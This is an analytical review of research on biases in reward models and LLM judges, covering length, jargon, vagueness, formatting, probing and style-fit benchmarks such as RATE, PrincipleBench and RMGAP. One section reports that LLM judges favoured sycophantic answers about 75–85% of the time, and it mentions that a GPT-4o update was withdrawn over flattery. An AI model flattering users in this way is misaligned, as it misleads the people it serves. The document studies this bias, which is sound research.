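Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, begin with the obvious shortcut, which is to sort existing answers by a feature such as positive sentiment and subtract the average score of one group from that of the other. If the negative answers happen to contain more typos, the result includes the effect of typos, and it can be large even when the reward model ignores sentiment. They propose to measure the average treatment effect instead:

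ATE = average of [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ]

Here x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₀ are versions of one answer that differ only in that y₁ has the feature and y₀ lacks it. Normally only one version exists, so the researchers had GPT-4o write the other, telling it to change only the feature.

When asked to change one feature of a text, GPT-4o changes others too. It nearly always corrects typos, for example, whatever the instruction. To see how much this matters, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not affect the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, also fixing the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Judging by these two versions, an opening vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin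 with a vowel again. It still scored −5.6, so the apparent effect disappeared once both texts had correct spelling.

RATE compares each rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite and leaves out the original. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from the original reviews and from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. They repeated the test with a classifier of positive and negative sentiment, whose scores should not depend on length, and sampled the reviews to make length and sentiment more strongly correlated. The double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

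The method is sure to work if the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's own. Typo correction meets the first condition, but other side effects may not. If GPT-4o adds facts when it lengthens an answer and drops facts when it shortens one, the effect of those facts doesn't cancel out and is included in the estimate for length. Reber and colleagues concede that judging the quality of the rewrites remains subjective.

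For leading reward models of 2024, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the simple comparison of averages did, and a larger effect of sentiment. The RATE paper suggests that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. One of the models, OffsetBias, was made by retraining an older model, FsfairX, to remove several biases, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the retraining reduced the effect of length less than it had seemed to, and it may have made the model penalise complexity.

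RATE uses no human judgements, so it can show whether a reward model responds to a feature, but not whether people respond the same way.

### Five features compared with human votes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, supplied the human side. They used the double-rewrite method to exaggerate one feature at a time in answers by GPT-4o:

- **Length:** padding an answer without adding substance.
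- **Structure:** setting out an answer as a list.
- **Jargon:** replacing ordinary words with technical ones.
- **Sycophancy:** agreeing with the user and praising the question.
- **Vagueness:** touching on many points without explaining any.

Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and for vagueness they used questions about research on language processing. Three people voted on each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority vote became the label. The four reward models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork's 2024 preference data. One of them, Skywork v0.2 Llama 8B, did poorly on Arena votes.

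The researchers report two measures. Skew for a reward model is the share of pairs in which it scores the exaggerated version higher, and skew for people is the share in which the majority chose that version. "Miscalibration" is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. The name is misleading, since calibration usually means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

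A reward model and people can have the same skew and still disagree on every pair. Suppose people choose the jargon version in pairs 1 to 50 and the plain version in pairs 51 to 100, and a reward model does the reverse. Both have a skew of 50%. If their choices were unrelated, a model with skew m and people with skew h would disagree on a share m(1 − h) + h(1 − m) of the pairs, and the reported rates can be compared with this figure.

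| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Disagreement if choices were unrelated | Reported disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 19% | 13–15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 53% | Under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 49% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Well below the models' | – | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 50% | 40.6% |

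The figure for length follows from the other four and the overall average of 39.4%. On jargon, the reward models agreed with people no more often than if their choices had been unrelated to people's. Their disagreement with people on structure was low mostly because both chose the structured version nearly every time. Two unrelated sets of choices with the same skews would disagree on only 19% of the pairs.

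The Arena votes don't show whether voters liked length itself or something that came with it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues padded answers without adding substance, the majority preferred the padded version in only a third of the pairs, which suggests that Arena voters mostly rewarded what the extra words contained. The reward models' skew of 60.1% is not far from indifference and is compatible with RATE's small effect for length. But if people dislike padding, reward models that are indifferent to it still disagree with human judgement.

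Averaged across the five features, the presence of an exaggerated feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's. The opposite signs matter more than the ratio, because on average the features made people slightly less likely to choose an answer and the model more likely to.

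They also tested three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges chose the sycophantic answer in about 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models did not choose it more often than people did, so not every kind of automatic scorer shares the tendency to reward flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

The rewriting instructions raise some doubt about whether each pair isolates a single quality. To make a vague answer specific, GPT-4o had to go deeper into the most relevant point, so the two versions differ in information as well as style. The published instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a printing error, because if the researchers had used that instruction, the "unstructured" answers would have kept their lists, and models and people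 would hardly have favoured one version so heavily.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

When opinion splits 60 to 40 between two versions, a panel of three sides with the larger group only 64.8% of the time. A second panel drawn from the same people would reach the opposite verdict on about 46% of such pairs (2 × 0.648 × 0.352). A reward model that always chose the more popular version would disagree with the panel on 35%. A flawless model could therefore score almost as badly on the measure Bharadwaj and colleagues use as the average they report.

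The length pairs may be close to this example. If 61% of people preferred the shorter version of every pair, panels of three would choose the longer one 34% of the time, and the observed figure is 33.7%. The researchers' agreement statistics also let readers calculate how often the three voters were unanimous.

| Feature | Pairs with a majority | Unanimous pairs | Share unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
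| Vagueness | 98 | 56 | 57% |
| Structure | 95 | 40 | 42% |
| Jargon | 91 | 29 | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 19 | 22% |
| Length | 89 | 14 | 16% |

Three people choosing at random between two options would all agree 25% of the time. Allowing ties lowers that figure a little, but the votes on length and sycophancy were about as divided as random votes would be. The 40.6% disagreement rate on sycophancy is therefore very weak evidence about reward models.

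Noise is a less plausible explanation for the disagreement on the other two problem features, vagueness and jargon. The share of unanimous pairs gives an estimate of how often a flawless model would disagree with the panel. This estimate is 8% to 29% for vagueness and 28% to 45% for jargon, depending on whether opinion is equally divided on all pairs or lopsided on some and even on others. The reported rates are above these ranges, at over 50% for both features. With about 90 pairs, the margin of error is some 10 points, so noise clearly doesn't explain all the disagreement on vagueness and probably doesn't on jargon.

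The vagueness votes have a different weakness. Crowd-workers recruited through the online platform Prolific voted on the other features, but the vagueness questions called for expert knowledge, so the three voters were the researchers themselves. They had already written that preferring vague answers to such questions would be "a clear flaw". Independent experts might well agree with them, but nobody has checked this on the same pairs.

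Votes by single users are noisier still. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares three LLM judges with one human vote on each of 2,351 pairs. All three judges contradicted the vote in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. The judges might share a bias, or the voter might have preferred an answer that most readers would think worse. The researchers can't separate the two explanations, but they note that once many votes were averaged, the judges were hardly ever all wrong about which system was better.

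### From uneven training data to a one-sided preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the models' preferences in 2,500 of the answer pairs used to train them. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

A reward model can turn a lean of only 54.4% into a consistent preference. Suppose it learns to add 0.18 to the score for jargon, which is what the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a 54.4% win rate if nothing else differs. In ordinary pairs, differences in accuracy or completeness usually outweigh 0.18. In a controlled pair those differences are gone, so the jargon version always scores higher. Skew would then be 100%, although the model predicts that only 54.4% of people would choose that version. Skew and disagreement depend only on which version scores higher,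 not on the size of the gap, so they can't show how much a feature would matter in an ordinary comparison. RATE's average effect does measure size, and the two methods are best used together.

Imbalances in the training data don't fully explain the disagreement, however. The imbalance is larger for structure than for jargon, but structure has the lowest rate of disagreement, because people also liked structured answers in the controlled pairs, while jargon has one of the highest. Disagreement seems to depend on whether the preference in the training data matches what readers want in the new setting. Jargon may have been useful in the training set's technical answers but tiresome in answers to everyday questions from Chatbot Arena.

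To repair the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They retrained each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these altered pairs per feature, and added some ordinary pairs for two of the features, structure and jargon. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points.

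| Feature | Change in disagreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 points | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 points | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 points | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. Retraining may have reduced agreement on structure, where the models' bias already matched people's. Every altered pair trains the model to associate the feature with the worse answer, whoever is asking, so the method corrects the model only where people dislike the feature. A reward model retrained against jargon might also undervalue it in an answer meant for specialists, and the test questions wouldn't reveal that.

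In the altered training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answer, so a reward model could lower its loss by learning to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting in general. This shortcut would not help on the test pairs, where GPT-4o rewrote both versions, so the gains on vagueness and jargon are probably real. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. This shows that the retrained models still recognised errors and unsafe answers, but it is not evidence about taste.

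One version of the reward model was retrained on 500 altered pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. Its skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% on length, from 47.5% to about 23% on jargon and from about 61% to 38.5% on vagueness. The jargon result is close to the human figure of 20.9%.

All four models came from one data collection, and newer ones may behave differently. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best results on correctness and on subjective votes in earlier comparisons. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that this model was still highly susceptible to several.

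### Bold type, lists and emoji

Formatting is easier to isolate than jargon or vagueness, because removing bold type from an answer leaves its words unchanged. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers containing a given pattern, removed the pattern and tested which version each model preferred, using 200 pairs for each pattern. The table gives the share of pairs in which the version with the pattern won, counting a tie as half a win.

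| Model | Kind | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | Generative | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| ArmoRM 8B | Scalar | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX 8B | Scalar | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias 8B | Scalar | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
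| Zephyr 7B | Implicit (DPO) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

"Format bias" varies too much between models to be one general tendency. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic favoured every pattern, whereas the three scalar models favoured bold type and mostly gave lower scores to answers with emoji and exclamation marks. Retraining FsfairX to produce OffsetBias weakened its preference for bold type but strengthened its preference for lists. Together with RATE's result on length and complexity, this suggests that removing one bias often shifts others.

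Zhang and colleagues hold that an unbiased model should have a win rate near 50% on every pattern, and RM-Bench takes a similar view of style. But Zhang and colleagues apply this standard unevenly, since they describe FsfairX as free of bias on emoji even though it chose the plain version 85% of the time. And 50% is the right target only if readers are indifferent. In the votes that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected, people chose the structured version about nine times in ten, so a reward model that scored 50% on lists would often disagree with them. ArmoRM's 98% win rate for bold type shows that it favours bold type, but without human votes on these 200 pairs we can't tell whether it does so more than people do.

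Zhang and colleagues also looked at pairs that people or GPT-4 had already labelled. The answers Arena voters preferred averaged 192 words, and the others averaged 160. In AlpacaEval, the answers GPT-4 preferred averaged 325 words, and the others averaged 239. They report that GPT-4 and people both favoured bold type, lists and exclamation marks, that GPT-4 usually did so more strongly, and that only GPT-4 favoured emoji and links. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels could therefore learn preferences that people don't have. These pairs were not written to differ in only one quality, so the preferred answers may also have differed in other ways.

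To test the effect of training data, the researchers removed every pair containing the formatting pattern from a set of about 71,600 and trained a reward model on the rest. They then trained other models with a few extra pairs in which the formatted version was always preferred.

| Extra pairs, as a share of the training set | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
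| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points, because the versions in each pair differed only in formatting and nothing else could explain the label. The model starts by giving both versions nearly the same score, so its prediction is wrong by about 0.5 and the whole correction falls on the formatting. The repair of jargon and vagueness used the same effect in the opposite direction. A developer can therefore change a reward model's response to a single feature with little data, and can also do so accidentally if a small batch is badly chosen.

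### Finding features from disagreements

All these studies began with a list of suspected features, so they would miss any feature that nobody suspected. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead gets its list from human judgements, though it studies LLM judges rather than trained reward models. According to the abstract, the researchers collected cases in which people and judges disagreed and derived features that might explain the difference. Then, in cases where people and judges agreed, they changed one feature of an answer and recorded whether the judge changed its choice.

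EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, a news report on the preprint, gives the main figures. The researchers used 1,830 unanimous mismatches from five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of choices on average across the judges. The average rates for the other features were 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for narrative structure. GPT-4o's highest rate was 39.4%, for lists. This matches the average disagreement in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* only by coincidence, since that figure measures how often models and people disagreed, not how often a judge reversed its choice.

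A reversal is an error only if people would have kept their original choice after the rewrite. That is doubtful for lists, because the voters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* strongly preferred structured answers. Reversal rates also combine changes in both directions. EconoTimes reports that changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's choice in 36.6% of separate tests, while Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, found that GPT-4o had almost no net preference for longer answers (−0.04, where zero is neutral). Both can be true if GPT-4o favours longer answers in some cases and shorter ones in others.

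Soumik's other results varied by judge. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers (+0.24 to +0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones (−0.12). All five judges showed style bias (0.10 to 0.76), mostly in favour of Markdown over plain prose.

*Auditing the Judge* also proposes a correction that requires no retraining. The researchers use a regression to estimate how much each feature influences a judge's decisions, then subtract that influence, much as LMSYS does for its leaderboard. According to EconoTimes, this undid about 31.8% of the shifts the rewrites had caused.

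### What a probe can find inside a reward model

Rewrites treat the reward model as a sealed box and look only at its scores. Probing examines the numbers inside it. A scalar reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from that list with one final set of weights, w:

r(x, y) = h · w

To probe for coherence, for example, researchers keep the reward model fixed and train a small classifier to predict from h whether people rated the answer coherent. If the classifier is accurate on new answers, h must contain information about coherence.

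In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, MRMBench, from such classifiers to cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from a safety dataset and the rest from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. In the easy version, each classifier chooses between two labels, such as "coherent" and "incoherent".

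| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM Llama 3.1 8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 | 79.6 |
| Eurus-RM 7B | 82.2 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 78.4 |
| RM-Gemma 2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (not a reward model) | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
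| Gemma 2 2B (not a reward model) | 68.7 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 64.9 | 88.4 | 74.2 | 69.2 |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences but struggle to capture all six dimensions at once. They report that PPO training produced better assistants when the reward model had a higher MRMBench score.

The scores support the first conclusion less than they seem to. Several unrelated models got exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity, and UltraRM-13B has nearly the same six scores as RM-Gemma 2B, apparently printed in the wrong columns. The most likely reason is that these classifiers learned nothing from h and always predicted the most common label, which would score 90.9% on complexity if 90.9% of the answers had that label. If so, a classifier that ignored the answers would average 74.4%. This isn't certain, because Huo and colleagues report a split of about 42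 to 58 for helpfulness after merging labels, and always predicting the most common label would then score 58% rather than 71.7%.

If it is right, GPM's lead over constant guessing comes entirely from harmlessness, where GPM scores 90.9% and constant guessing scores 54.5%. On coherence, the quality nearest to clarity, no reward model does appreciably better than 72.5%, leaving aside UltraRM's misplaced figure. Even then, reward models might contain information about coherence. Most of HelpSteer2's answers were about equally coherent, and if the same is true of its predecessor, a classifier had little difference to detect.

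The last two rows show a separate problem. Language models with no reward-model training score only a few points lower than many that have had it. Much of what a probe finds in a reward model was therefore already there from its training as a language model, and may be unrelated to what the model later learned to reward.

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that a quality affects the score. Suppose the reward model computes its score from a vector h with two numbers, one for clarity and one for length, and the final weights are 0 and 0.5. Answer A is clear and short, with h = (3, 1), and answer B is muddled and long, with h = (1, 4). A probe has its own weights, so it can use the first number to identify the clearer answer every time. The reward model still scores A at 0.5 and B at 2.0, because its weight on clarity is 0. A reward model can therefore represent a quality that has no effect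 on the assistant it is used to train.

Huo and colleagues try to close this gap by measuring the distance between an answer's h and the typical h for each label. They treat a small distance as a sign that the score relies on that quality. They report that using these distances to gauge confidence in the scores raised a trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval by 5.2 points. The distances may therefore help identify unreliable scores, but in the example above they would still indicate that clarity is important, because the calculation doesn't include the weights.

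A causal test has to change the model's internal numbers and observe the score. For the last layer of a scalar model, this takes only arithmetic, because shifting h by d changes the score by d · w. In the example, raising clarity by 1 leaves the score unchanged, while raising length by 1 adds 0.5. Earlier layers require an experiment because their effect on the score passes through the rest of the network. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inside the Unfair Judge* that research on bias in LLM judges has focused too much on inputs and outputs, and they look for the mechanism inside the model. Tests of internal numbers can mix up qualities that occur together, as natural pairs can. If clear answers in the probe's training data were also shorter, the probe's "clarity" direction will partly represent brevity, and researchers would need controlled rewrites to separate the two.

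## Tests that state which quality is wanted

No fixed set of preferences suits both a reader who wants a short, formal answer and one who wants a long, chatty one. Developers can instead give the reward model a criterion, such as "avoids repetition", and train it to judge answers by that criterion. People with different tastes can test such a model as long as they agree on which of two answers better meets the criterion.

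A reward model can follow a stated criterion well and still disagree with many readers. Suppose 80% of readers want a formal answer and the rest want a casual one, and a reward model told to favour formality picks the more formal answer 90% of the time. It would match a randomly chosen reader in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases, and even a perfect judge of formality would match only 80%. How well a score for following criteria measures agreement with human judgement therefore depends on where the criteria came from.

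### From written comments to yes-or-no judgements

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) took their training criteria from people's written comments. They used NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Feedback dataset, which has 40,821 prompts with two answers each. Up to three annotators wrote a paragraph about each answer. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, listed the criteria in each paragraph, quoted the words that supported each one, and marked whether the answer met it. For example, when an annotator praised a coding answer but wanted inline comments, the model recorded the criterion "includes inline comments" with the verdict "no".

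The researchers discarded criteria whose supporting quotation didn't match the comment and criteria that an answer met only partially. They then kept a criterion only if all the other annotators had mentioned something similar. Most of the removals came from this last filter, and about 100,000 of the initial 1.2 million criteria remained. After merging similarly worded criteria from different annotators, the researchers had 33,000 training examples with 1,414 distinct criteria. The most common words were "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance". Three volunteers checked 126 extracted criteria against the original comments, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time.

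The consensus filter removes annotators' mistakes but also anything that only one reader cared about. Wang and colleagues chose its strictness by spot checks and then compared three settings on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Both benchmarks test correctness, so the comparison doesn't show which setting is best for matters of taste.

To build a scalar reward model, they trained Llama 3.3 70B to read a prompt, an answer and a criterion, and to reply "Yes" or "No". The score is

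r = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

An answer to which the model assigns a 90% probability of meeting the criterion scores log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and one at 60% scores about 0.4. The model scores one answer at a time, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. A generative version, built on Qwen3-32B, generates written reasoning before its reply and uses the same formula.

RM-Bench gives the best evidence that a stated criterion changes what the score depends on. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in its easy pairs, and the wrong answer has it in its hard pairs. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data got 89.2% of the easy pairs right but only 64.2% of the hard pairs. With criteria such as "accuracy of facts", the new scalar model got 85.5% and 80.5%, so the gap shrank from 25 points to 5. A version trained only on the criterion "helpfulness" got 72.2%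 of the hard pairs right, so about half of the improvement on hard pairs came with the yes-or-no training and half with the variety of criteria.

The model doesn't always respond to a criterion as a person would. On JudgeBench's reasoning puzzles, the scalar model got 74.5% right when Wang and colleagues used the criterion "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection with logic, and 69.4% when they used "accuracy of information". The difference is five puzzles out of 98 and could be chance, but the more relevant criterion should have had a clear advantage.

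### Clarity and repetition in PrincipleBench

Wang and colleagues also introduced PrincipleBench, which tests reward models on more than correctness. They built it from an earlier NVIDIA dataset, whose annotators had marked whether each answer contained any of seven faults. They reworded each fault as a quality and kept a pair of answers only if all three annotators agreed that one had the quality and the other lacked it. Readers can work out the number of pairs for each quality from the published percentages.

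| Criterion | Fault that annotators marked | Concerns | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of expression | Awkward phrasing or formatting | Style | 32 |
| Avoidance of repetition | Repetition | Style | 39 |
| Alignment with prompt | Irrelevant information | Content and style | 59 |
| Accuracy of facts | Incorrect information | Correctness | 94 |
| Completeness of essential information | Missing information | Correctness | 89 |
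| Adherence to prompt requirements | Missed requirement | Following instructions | 150 |
| Language compliance | Wrong language | Following instructions | 24 |

Only 71 of the 487 pairs (15%) concern clarity or repetition, and none concerns warmth or formality. The pairs are also easy to judge because hardly any reader would want the faults in them, and the unanimity rule makes them easier still.

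In the next table, "Flexible Principles" is NVIDIA's name for its new models. The third column shows whether a model can take a criterion from the user.

| Model | Kind | Takes a criterion | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench | Clarity | Repetition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible Principles 70B | Scalar | Yes | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 100 | 89.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, similar data | Scalar | No | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 | 84.4 | 89.7 | 91.5 |
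| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 70B | Scalar | No | 79.9 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | Scalar | No | 70.7 | 66.9 | 87.5 | 93.8 | 89.7 | 81.9 |
| Flexible Principles 32B | Generative | Yes | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | Generative | No | 82.7 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 89.7 | 80.9 |
| RM-R1 32B | Generative | No | 83.9 | 66.0 | 73.9 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 73.4 |
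| RewardAnything 8B | Generative | Yes | 83.1 | 62.6 | 73.5 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 61.7 |
| R3 14B | Generative | Yes | 84.9 | 60.9 | 67.2 | 56.3 | 79.5 | 66.0 |

The Bradley-Terry model is not given the criterion, yet it scores only 2.1 points lower than the scalar model that is, a difference of ten pairs and within the margin of error. A PrincipleBench score is therefore weak evidence of whether a reward model follows a criterion. A model can score well by preferring whichever answer is better overall, because an answer with one of these faults is usually the worse one. A test of criterion-following needs pairs in which each answer is better on a different criterion, such as a clear answer with an error and an accurate but awkward one.

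The scores are more useful as evidence about ordinary reward models. Where three people agreed that one answer was awkwardly phrased and the other wasn't, the three scalar models that weren't given a criterion scored the better-phrased answer higher in 84% to 94% of cases. The same kind of model does much worse on subjective votes. However, the answers may also have differed in accuracy or completeness, so the models may not have been responding to phrasing.

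Every generative model scored lower on PrincipleBench than every scalar one, partly because of the scoring rule. As on JudgeBench, a generative model that compares two answers gets credit only if it picks the right one in both orders. RewardAnything got 77.1% of JudgeBench's pairs right when the correct answer came first and 65.1% when it came second, but 62.6% in both orders. This shared rule may also explain why, across the nine models, PrincipleBench scores correlate at 0.67 with JudgeBench scores but at −0.46 with RM-Bench scores, although JudgeBench and RM-Bench both test correctness.

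The rule doesn't explain the result of NVIDIA's own generative model, which scores each answer separately. Wang and colleagues suggest that generative models give too little weight to qualities such as clarity because they usually start from reasoning models trained to get correct results. Some of the figures fit this explanation. The generative Flexible Principles model scores 14 points lower than the scalar one on clarity, repetition and relevance combined, and 6 points lower on the other four criteria. But it also does worse on accuracy, which its reasoning should have helped, and the Nemotron Super model falls further behind the Bradley-Terry model on the other four criteria than on those three. The two Flexible Principles models also differ in base model and size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

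### Fitting the style to the occasion in RMGAP

RMGAP, published in May 2026, contains 1,097 items, including the armed-robbery example that Zhou and Li use to illustrate formality. For each item, language models wrote four answers to the same request in different styles. Each style combines levels from 1 to 5 for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each one, describing a situation that the answer would suit best. Models paraphrased each new prompt twice, which gives 12 prompts per item.

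Each answer is right for one of the four situations and wrong for the other three. Unlike PrincipleBench, this design prevents a reward model from gaining by always favouring long or formal answers. A model that ignored the prompt would do no better than chance, getting 50% of pairs and 25% of best-of-four choices right.

Zhou and Li tested 24 setups. The last column shows how often a model ranked the four answers in the same order under all three phrasings of a prompt.

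| Model | How it scores | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | Scalar reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Ranks all four answers | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four answers | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Probability of "Yes" | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | Score from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
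| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Score from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Random guessing | – | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| A model that ignores the prompt | – | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The best reward models clearly take some account of the occasion, but they still pick the wrong one of two answers about 30% of the time. If errors in the three comparisons were independent, 70% accuracy on pairs would give 0.7³, or 34%, on best-of-four. The actual figure is higher, at 49%, because the three comparisons share one right answer. If scores follow normal distributions of equal width, 70% on pairs corresponds to about 47% on best-of-four. The low best-of-four result is therefore roughly what the pairwise result predicts, although Zhou and Li treat it as a further weakness.

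Of the benchmarks, RMGAP comes closest to testing formality, but Zhou and Li publish no separate score for it. In their armed-robbery item, the terse legal definition and the casual explanation for teenagers differ on all five scales, so a reward model could choose correctly by length alone. Across the benchmark, the tersest answers average 528 tokens and the most verbose 1,117. Length varies less with formality, with the most casual answers averaging 835 tokens and the most formal 795.

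One pair of answers in the armed-robbery item differs mainly in formality. The casual explanation for teenagers and a formal legal analysis are both verbose, non-technical and rigorously structured, but they are four levels apart on formality and two on objectivity. This total of six breaks the benchmark's rule that any two styles must be at least eight levels apart, so other items may break it too. Sorting the results for pairs like this one by their difference in formality would show whether reward models respond to formality.

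Zhou and Li told the model that wrote the prompts not to name any style, but the prompt for the legal definition asks for something "precise" and "objective", and another asks for "no legal jargon". Some prompts also ask for specific content. The prompt for the legal analysis asks about robbers' typical methods, which the matching answer barely covers. A reward model therefore has to weigh how well an answer fits both the topic and the tone.

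RMGAP probably understates what LLM judges can do. The judges are instructed to assess relevance, factuality and helpfulness, with no mention of whether the tone suits the reader. Ties also count as errors, which puts judges that give scores from 1 to 10 at a disadvantage. Llama 3.1 8B, used in this way, got 30% of pairs right, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it gave many answers equal scores rather than because it preferred the wrong style.

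#### Consistency under paraphrase

A reward model should give the same ranking when a request is reworded. The best scalar model did so 58% of the time. This is better than it sounds, because four answers can be ranked in 24 ways and swapping just the bottom two counts as a failure. Judges that ranked all four answers together gave the same ranking at most 16% of the time. The researchers shuffled the answers for these judges, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to the order of the answers and not the wording of the prompt.

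Consistent rankings mean little if they are inaccurate. The two implicit reward models kept the same ranking 56% and 59% of the time but got only about 55% of pairs right. One would expect this if the prompt had little effect on their scores.

RM-Mistral's results were probably due to a technical fault. It got 50.0% of pairs and 25.2% of best-of-four choices right, about the same as guessing. One scalar model, presumably this one, also had a consistency of just 0.6%. A model that merely ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, so these scores look random. A complete inability to judge style is less likely, because RM-Mistral had done better than the other scalar models on WritingPreferenceBench.

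#### Who decided what fits

In RMGAP, the correct answer to a prompt is the one that a language model wrote the prompt to suit, and no reader chose it. Two other models then reviewed each set of prompts, with GPT-5.1 settling disagreements, and a set passed if its average ratings reached 7 out of 10. A prompt that suited its answer poorly could therefore pass if the other three in its set were good.

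People inspected a random 20% of the items. Zhou and Li don't report how many items the inspectors rejected, or how often a person who saw only the prompt and the four answers would pick the intended one. The best reward model picked it 49% of the time, which would be a serious failure if people picked it 95% of the time. If people picked it only 60% of the time, much of the model's shortfall would come from the benchmark.

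### Labels from language models in RABench

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 criteria covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set aside 50 for a benchmark called RABench. One criterion for tone favours encouraging and helpful answers. Ten language models answered prompts from RewardBench while trying to follow a criterion. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm kept the longest ranking that enough of the four (for example, three) supported.

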